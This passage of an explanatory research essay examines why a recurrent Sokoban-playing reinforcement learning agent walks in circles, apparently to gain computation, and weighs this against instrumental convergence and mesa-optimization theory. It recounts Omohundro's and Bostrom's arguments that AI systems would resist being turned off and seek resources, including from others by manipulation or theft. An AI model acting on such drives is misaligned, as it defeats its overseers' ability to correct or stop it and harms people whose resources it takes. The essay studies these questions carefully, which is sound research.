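Here *v*₅(*s*) is the expected return of the five-repetition agent from state *s*, and γ is the discount rate. In several successful games of a task where the agent picks up boxes and carries them to targets, the loss peaked in the first half and then fell towards zero. Ghugare and colleagues explain that early choices are difficult and important, while the last few boxes are easy to place. DRC(3,3) also paces mostly early in the game, when extra computation would help most if the same holds in Sokoban.

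Their agent uses a fixed number of repetitions, however, so it can't use more of them for difficult decisions. In 2016, Graves proposed adaptive computation time, which lets a recurrent network use more computation steps on some inputs than on others. Researchers have studied such methods extensively in recurrent networks but have seldom used them for agents trained by reinforcement learning.

Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Actor*, built an agent that adjusts its computation to each position. It passes its internal representation through the same transformer block up to 16 times and calculates the probabilities of its possible moves after each pass, or "loop". It acts once the probabilities have almost stopped changing:

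*D*(*p*ₗ₋₁, *p*ₗ) < τ

In this rule, *p*ₗ is the set of probabilities after loop *l*, *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ), and τ is a threshold the researchers chose.

On Boxoban levels it solved, the agent used about 6 loops when one push remained and more than 10 when 19 remained, with an almost steady increase in between. On levels it failed, the number of loops had no clear relation to the pushes remaining. More loops also made the plan easier to decode. A probe for the next push of an optimal solution was right 50% of the time after one loop and 75% after sixteen, but for the sixteenth push ahead, accuracy rose only from 27% to 30%.

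Versions that always used 4 or 8 loops solved substantially fewer levels than the adaptive agent. A version that always used 16 did as well, but the adaptive agent stopped before the limit in more than 95% of cases and ran over 60% faster.

These results make it more plausible that a Sokoban agent would need extra time at the start of a level, when many pushes remain. But they don't show that reinforcement learning taught the agent to weigh the value of that time. The researchers wrote the stopping rule, and the training objective they describe doesn't charge the agent for loops. Training could change the number of loops only indirectly, by changing how quickly the probabilities settle. (The agent in *Learning When to Think*, by contrast, learns its stopping point from the return.)

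A stable choice can also be wrong, as it was on Bush and colleagues' corridor levels. In such cases, a rule that ends computation once the probabilities settle would end it too early.

DRC(3,3) may follow a similar rule that nobody built in, tending to circle while its most probable move keeps changing. FAR.AI could check this by recording the move probabilities at each step and measuring how much they change before a cycle, during it and just before the first push. If these changes cause the cycles, the probabilities should be unusually unstable when a cycle begins and settle before the agent pushes a box. Finding this pattern would not show whether the agent was waiting or making false starts, but it would identify a signal that could control the pacing.

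### Whether free computation would make pacing disappear

If an agent paces because it needs computation, it should stop when it can get as much computation as it needs within a single step. None of these studies tests this prediction, because none of the agents combines a memory with computation that varies from step to step:

| Agent | Computation before each move | Memory between steps | Pacing |
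|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 9 layer passes | Yes | Yes |
| DRC(1,1) | 1 layer pass | Yes | Yes |
| ResNet | Fixed | No | Almost never cycles |
| Anokhin and colleagues' recurrent agents | 1 to 16 layers, fixed for each agent | Yes | Not reported |
| Ghugare and colleagues' agent | Fixed number of repetitions | No | Could not add computation |
| Rusch and colleagues' agent | Up to 16 loops, depending on the position | No | Could not add computation |

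Looped Actor restarts its computation at every step, so walking in a circle would gain it nothing. If it never paced, that could be because it has no memory rather than because it can already compute for as long as it needs. Rusch and colleagues also wiped the memory of the DRC(3,3) they trained for comparison, so it had nothing to gain from pacing either.

The missing agent would be a DRC that keeps its memory between steps but can run a variable number of ticks before each move without penalty. Experimenters would compare its early cycles with those of an ordinary DRC(3,3) on levels that both solve. A simpler first experiment would be to train DRCs with 1, 3, 9 and 27 ticks per step. If pacing makes up for a shortage of computation, it should become rarer as the number of ticks rises, at least until more ticks stop improving the plan.

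Penalizing the agent for each tick would give a more exact prediction. In the earlier example, an idle step loses the agent about 0.24 points, or 0.08 per tick. Ticks within a step don't delay later rewards, so the agent should prefer them to pacing if the penalty is below 0.08 points per tick. Above that, pacing should come back.

If free ticks made pacing disappear, that would confirm that the circles depend on unfinished computation. It would not show that DRC(3,3) circles in order to compute, because free ticks would also prevent false starts. Any cycles that remained would have to come from noise, from a plan that changes as the player moves, or from a failure to use the ticks.

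### The comparison with language models

Taufeeque and colleagues compare their agent's behavior with that of language models that use extra computation when they answer a question, such as DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained to reason by reinforcement learning. Both kinds of system get more computation through their ordinary outputs, the language model by writing more text and DRC(3,3) by taking more steps. But the text also stores intermediate results that the model can read again, so longer reasoning can help it through what it has written as well as through the extra computation. Walking in a circle leaves the board unchanged, so the DRC has to keep its progress in its hidden state. The penalties may also differ. If training rewards only the final answer, a language model loses no reward by reasoning for longer, whereas the Sokoban agent is penalised for every step. The closest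 parallel to pacing would be a model that keeps writing longer answers to difficult questions although its training penalises length.

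## Whether pacing is an instrumental pursuit of computation

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Pacing brings the Sokoban agent no direct reward. If the agent paces to gain computation and uses it to solve levels, then computation looks like an instrumental goal. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that advanced AI systems would tend to seek resources, including computing power, whatever their final goals were. Pacing could be a small example of this. But their arguments are about agents that work out what would serve their goals, and a trained habit can produce the same movements without that reasoning.

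### Why agents with different goals might seek the same resources

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all advanced AI systems would share certain drives, including drives to acquire resources and use them efficiently. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) illustrates this with a chess robot. The robot has a reason to resist being turned off, because it can't play chess afterwards, and a reason to gather space, time, energy and matter, because more of them would help it play. The same reasons would apply to almost any other goal.

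Computation is one of these resources. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) argues that the chess robot would try to make its search algorithm more efficient, because it has to make an improvement only once to benefit from it for as long as it runs. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined an extreme case in which an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis consumes the Earth to build supercomputers.

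Bostrom (2012) called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to the thesis, some things would make an agent more likely to reach its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes cognitive enhancement and resources, and he notes that a superintelligence could use more computing power to run faster and for longer.

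Bostrom also says that an agent may prefer to be less intelligent if intelligence requires time and effort. His example is the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. The Sokoban agent faces a similar trade-off at each step, because its training penalizes the time it spends computing.

*Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft philosophy paper, disputes the thesis. It considers an agent with randomly selected desires and concludes that we shouldn't think she is more likely than not to choose acts that promote her own cognitive enhancement or resource acquisition. One reader objected that the draft's models contain no actions that put the agent in a better position to pursue her goals later, which is the kind of action at issue.

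Pacing is plausibly an instrumental action, since it can improve the plan the agent uses to choose its later moves. But instrumental convergence is a claim about many different goals, and FAR.AI's agents all learned to put boxes on targets. Testing it would mean training networks in the same rooms on other goals. Some of these, such as lining up the boxes along a wall, should require planning, while others, such as walking to the nearest corner, should not. If agents tend to seek computation whenever it is useful, pacing should appear with most of the goals that require planning and with few of the others.

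Omohundro also uses going round in circles as an example of irrational behavior. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep driving between them, wasting time and energy without being better off. Pacing also returns the recurrent agent to its starting square, but the agent's memory has changed by then. The comparison fits the ResNet better, because the ResNet has no memory and so gains nothing from a loop.

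### When more thinking is worth the delay

The convergence thesis gives agents a reason to want computation but doesn't tell them when to stop. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald studied this problem in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning, and they treated each computation as an action with a benefit and a cost:

value of computation = expected value of the action chosen after computing − expected value of the action that looks best now − cost of the delay

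An agent should continue to compute as long as some computation has a positive value, and then act.

For example, suppose the Sokoban agent is about to push a box. There is an 80% chance that the push is good and the rest of the game is worth 4 points, and a 20% chance that it locks the level and the rest is worth −1. Pushing now is worth 3 points on average. Suppose two steps of pacing would give the agent time to work out whether the push is good, and that another push is worth 4 points if it isn't. The agent would then get 4 points in either case, or about 3.57 after the step penalties and discounting, which is 0.57 more than pushing at once. If the risk of locking the level were only 5%, pushing at once would be worth 3.75 points and the agent should not pace. The break-even risk is just under 9%.

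In this theory, computation is valuable only if it could change what the agent does. An agent may not know how to place its last box, but if its first push is right under every possible plan, it gains nothing by thinking before that push, because it can work out the rest as it goes. An ideal agent would therefore pace when it is unsure of its first push, not whenever its plan is incomplete.

An agent can't know exactly what a computation will reveal without doing it, so Russell and Wefald proposed estimating this from past computations. They also considered a simplified rule in which the agent evaluates one computation at a time. This rule undervalues computations that help only in combination. The Sokoban network can take about four steps to replace a wrong turn in a planned route, so a single step may look useless even when four would let the agent solve the level. An agent following the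 simplified rule would often push too soon. The trained agent often does too, though possibly for other reasons.

Bostrom notes that in the standard formal models, information never has negative value, because an ideal agent can ignore it. But on some Sokoban levels, extra computation makes the network's plan worse, so it has negative value even before counting the delay.

An agent can do what the theory prescribes without calculating any of these quantities. FAR.AI's network receives only an image of the level, not its reward, so doubling the step penalty after training would not change how it plays.

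The reward lost to delay also varies much less between levels than the benefit of thinking. Training could therefore account for this loss with a fixed threshold, and the network would only need some signal of whether its plan was ready. It could then come close to the ideal rule without representing either the loss from delay or the value of computation.

### Three claims about why the agent paces

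The statement that the agent paces "to get computation" can mean at least three things:

| Claim | What it says | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Selected habit | Training preserved the loops because they gave the network useful computation | Evidence that loops raised the return during training by improving plans |
| Readiness control | The agent loops while an internal signal indicates that its plan isn't ready | Changing that signal alone starts or stops the loops |
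| Represented means | The network represents that looping will help it reach its goal, and loops for that reason | A representation of the effect of further computation that influences whether the agent loops |

More than one of these can be true. For instance, training could have selected a habit that is under readiness control. Omohundro and Bostrom's arguments mainly concern represented means, because they assume agents that choose actions for their consequences.

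### A habit that training selected

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, which people designed to keep water in the bottle but which isn't itself optimizing anything. If pacing is only a selected habit, its purpose similarly comes from the training process, and the network needn't have a goal of gaining computation.

Several findings make it plausible that training selected pacing as a habit. Extra time helps the agent solve levels, and the reward scheme can favor pacing if the agent does it selectively. The retrained agents also used NOOPs more when the penalty for them was smaller. In their 2026 slides, Taufeeque and colleagues state as fact that the agent learned during training to pace in order to get more time and compute.

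That statement goes further than the evidence, because nobody has ruled out that the loops are false starts that training never removed. In that case, the network would still benefit from the extra computation, but that would not be why the loops exist.

### Pacing that depends on the plan

Readers of FAR.AI's forum post suggested that the network might have learned a simple rule, either to pace at the start of a level or to pace when it is "confused". Only the second rule would make pacing depend on the state of the plan.

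The thinking-step experiments show that pacing depends on something in the network's memory, but that could be a record of elapsed time rather than the quality of the plan. One channel rises steadily over the game. If it also rises during thinking steps, and the agent cycles only while it is low, then six thinking steps would remove early cycles even if the plan had not improved.

FAR.AI found that plans were poorer at the start of cycles than at ordinary steps at the same point in the game, which is evidence against this timer explanation. However, some of that difference may come from locked levels. A more direct test would set the timer channel to a later value at the start of a level, without running any extra ticks. If the cycles disappeared, pacing would depend at least partly on time.

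Another test follows from a question that a reader asked under the forum post, about what would happen if the corridor in the middle of a level were longer. A longer corridor adds squares to the solution but no new decisions. It distinguishes between three rules:

- An agent that paces for a fixed time would pace as long as before.
- An agent that paces until its route is complete would pace for longer, because the network extends routes one square at a time.
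- An agent that follows Russell and Wefald's rule would not pace for longer if the first push was clearly right, however long the corridor was.

The researchers could also run the trained network for six ticks per step instead of three. If the agent paces to get more time to plan, it should then need about half as many pacing steps. The network might behave oddly because it never ran this way in training, but the same is true of thinking steps.

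Bush and colleagues' agent pushed too soon on corridor levels, which suggests that any readiness signal would be unreliable. Readiness could therefore plausibly control pacing only in a weak sense, where the agent tends to stall when its immediate plan is visibly unsettled. No experiment has yet changed only the plan's readiness on ordinary levels and measured the effect on pacing.

### Computation as a represented means

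To represent computation as a means, the network would need some internal equivalent of "if I walk in a circle, I will have a better plan". It would then have to predict changes in its own memory as well as on the board.

Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the kernels that extend routes amount to part of a model of the game, because they encode how each move changes a position. This model covers the positions of boxes and the player, but nobody has reported anything in the network that predicts what its plan will look like after more ticks.

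The network also seems to compare routes without counting the penalty for each step. The path channels, which hold the planned moves, resemble a value function in that when two moves conflict, the one with the stronger activation is chosen. But the activations don't weaken for longer paths, as they should if they included the penalty. The network's separate estimate of future reward is used only for training and does not feed into its choice of moves.

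These findings make it less likely that the network represents pacing as a means to an end, but they don't rule it out. The group could not interpret 21 of the network's 96 channels, and such a representation could also be spread over many channels. The pacing probe's weak result adds little evidence, since a network could represent that it is in a cycle without representing what the cycle is for.

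Behavior alone is unlikely to show whether this network paces in order to gain computation. Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed actions by changing what an action leads to and watching whether an animal adjusts at once. Omohundro (2008) describes a similar flexibility in AI systems, arguing that a system averse to changing its own code would look for other ways to get the same benefits, such as building external assistants to do the computation. FAR.AI's agents did replace walking with NOOPs, but only after 800 million steps of training with the new action, so the change is evidence of flexibility in the training process rather than in the agent.

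A better test would train a different agent on many combinations of step penalty and ticks per step, giving it the current values of both along with the image. If it then paced by the right amount for combinations it had never encountered, it would probably have learned something general about when extra computation is worth the step penalty. An agent that had only learned a separate habit for each combination would do worse. Success would be a reason to look for a representation of computation as a means, but it would not prove that the agent had one.

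Researchers' wording can make the evidence seem stronger than it is. In the slides, Taufeeque and colleagues write that the agent waits for the moment "when it thinks it can solve the level". This may be harmless shorthand for readiness control, but it could also suggest that the agent has beliefs about its own abilities. Bostrom warns against describing machines this way, citing someone who complains that a vending machine is taking a long time to think about their hot chocolate.

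### Whether the network searches

FAR.AI studied this network as a possible mesa-optimizer, which is an optimizer produced by another optimizer, in this case the training algorithm. Whether the network is one depends largely on whether it searches. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. Taufeeque and colleagues define search similarly, as considering many plans, evaluating them by their predicted outcomes and picking the best.

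The group's conclusions have changed several times. Their July 2024 forum post called the network a mesa-optimizer, although a comment from the group below the post called it only a good "candidate". The October 2024 version of their paper says the evidence "highly suggests" that the network runs a search algorithm, but also says that it could be using heuristics that take several steps.

The October version based this judgment mainly on behavior, and its probe results supported it less. The group could not find several plans represented at once, or anything that would choose between them, but they did see plans change. In one level, the probe first showed the fourth box going down and to the right, but the agent later took a different route. In another experiment, they edited the network's memory for four steps to steer a box along a detour. When they stopped, the network computed a shorter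 route and followed it. Either a search or a process that keeps adjusting a single plan could produce these revisions.

The May 2025 version reports, with low confidence, that the network does no explicit search. But later analysis of the network found some of the missing components of search. When a box has two equally good routes, the network represents both at once, and the two representations compete. The group also found the route-extending kernels and the competition between directions in four other networks trained from different random starting weights, so these mechanisms are not peculiar to one training run.

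Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from the dissection that mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. On one slide, they call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" but credit it with only "sort of a value function".

There is a fairly good case that the network performs search. It represents alternative routes, extends them with a partial model of the game, abandons those that run into obstacles and settles on one. It doesn't seem to compare their lengths. It usually settles on a shorter route because that route connects the box to the target first. This alone doesn't rule out search, because breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, also finds shortest routes by exploring outwards and stopping at the first one that connects.

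However, the competition is between directions on individual squares. The dissection doesn't describe any comparison between complete solutions or between orders of pushing the boxes, and the order often determines whether a level can be solved. The network may search for routes but rely on learned heuristics to choose the order.

The case for an explicit objective is weaker. Targets produce positive activations, so the network represents where boxes should go. But its preference for short routes comes from how fast routes grow, and the group could exploit this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Biases in the weights also help decide between equally good routes. Hubinger and colleagues' definition fits if a target that attracts routes counts as an explicit objective, but nobody has found a score that the network calculates for each plan, which a stricter reading of the definition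 would require.

Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer does not settle whether it paces to gain computation time. A mesa-optimizer could search for ways to move boxes and still pace out of habit, because its search covers the board and not its own computation. A network with no search could also learn to stall until some activation became strong enough. To link pacing to mesa-optimization, researchers would have to show that the network compares pacing with pushing a box immediately.

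### Planning or deeper feature extraction

Because Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires internal search, a reader of the forum post asked whether the network plans during the extra time or only extracts more complex features from the image. Nobody in the thread answered.

In the October 2024 version, Taufeeque and colleagues respond to a similar objection that extra time might help only by letting information travel further across the image. They point out that the network already shares a summary of the whole board between squares. The ResNet can also combine information over a much larger area in a single pass, yet it plays worse. They call this weak evidence, which seems right because the two networks also differ in memory, size and training results.

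The later dissection answers this better because it shows that the features the network computes over successive ticks are mostly planned moves, which it extends, erases and replaces. More ticks do amount to a deeper network, as the reader suggested, but a deeper network can also plan, as the ResNet seems to do. It is more useful to distinguish features that describe the current position from features that represent future moves, and most of the channels the group identified represent future moves.

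### Where the analogy with resource seeking ends

Omohundro includes time among the basic resources an AI would seek, but the Sokoban agent doesn't acquire time by pacing. Each level has a fixed step limit, and every step of pacing counts toward it. The agent gives up time and reward for more computation, which is closer to a chess player thinking longer about a difficult move than to one getting a faster computer.

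Pacing also doesn't help the agent on later levels. The network's weights stay the same, it still runs three ticks per step, and it starts the next level without the plan it just made. The agent has to give up reward again whenever it needs more time, whereas the chess robot that improves its search algorithm benefits in every later game.

Pacing also takes nothing from anyone. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* warns that AI systems will have reasons to obtain resources held by others through trade, manipulation, theft or even murder. In Sokoban there is no one to take computation from, and the agent has no action that would give it a faster processor or more memory. Its behavior is therefore no evidence either way about whether an agent with such options would use them.

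Bostrom's argument applies most strongly to agents that can gain resources while giving up little. He expects that agents without the necessary technology will often have to give up more than the extra resources are worth to them. The Sokoban agent is in a similar position because it loses reward with every extra step, and on most levels it doesn't pace at all. If training did select pacing for the computation it provides, then ordinary reinforcement learning can teach an agent to accept a penalty in exchange for computation, even when computation isn't rewarded directly. To learn whether agents also take computation that belongs to others, researchers would have to study agents that are able to do so.
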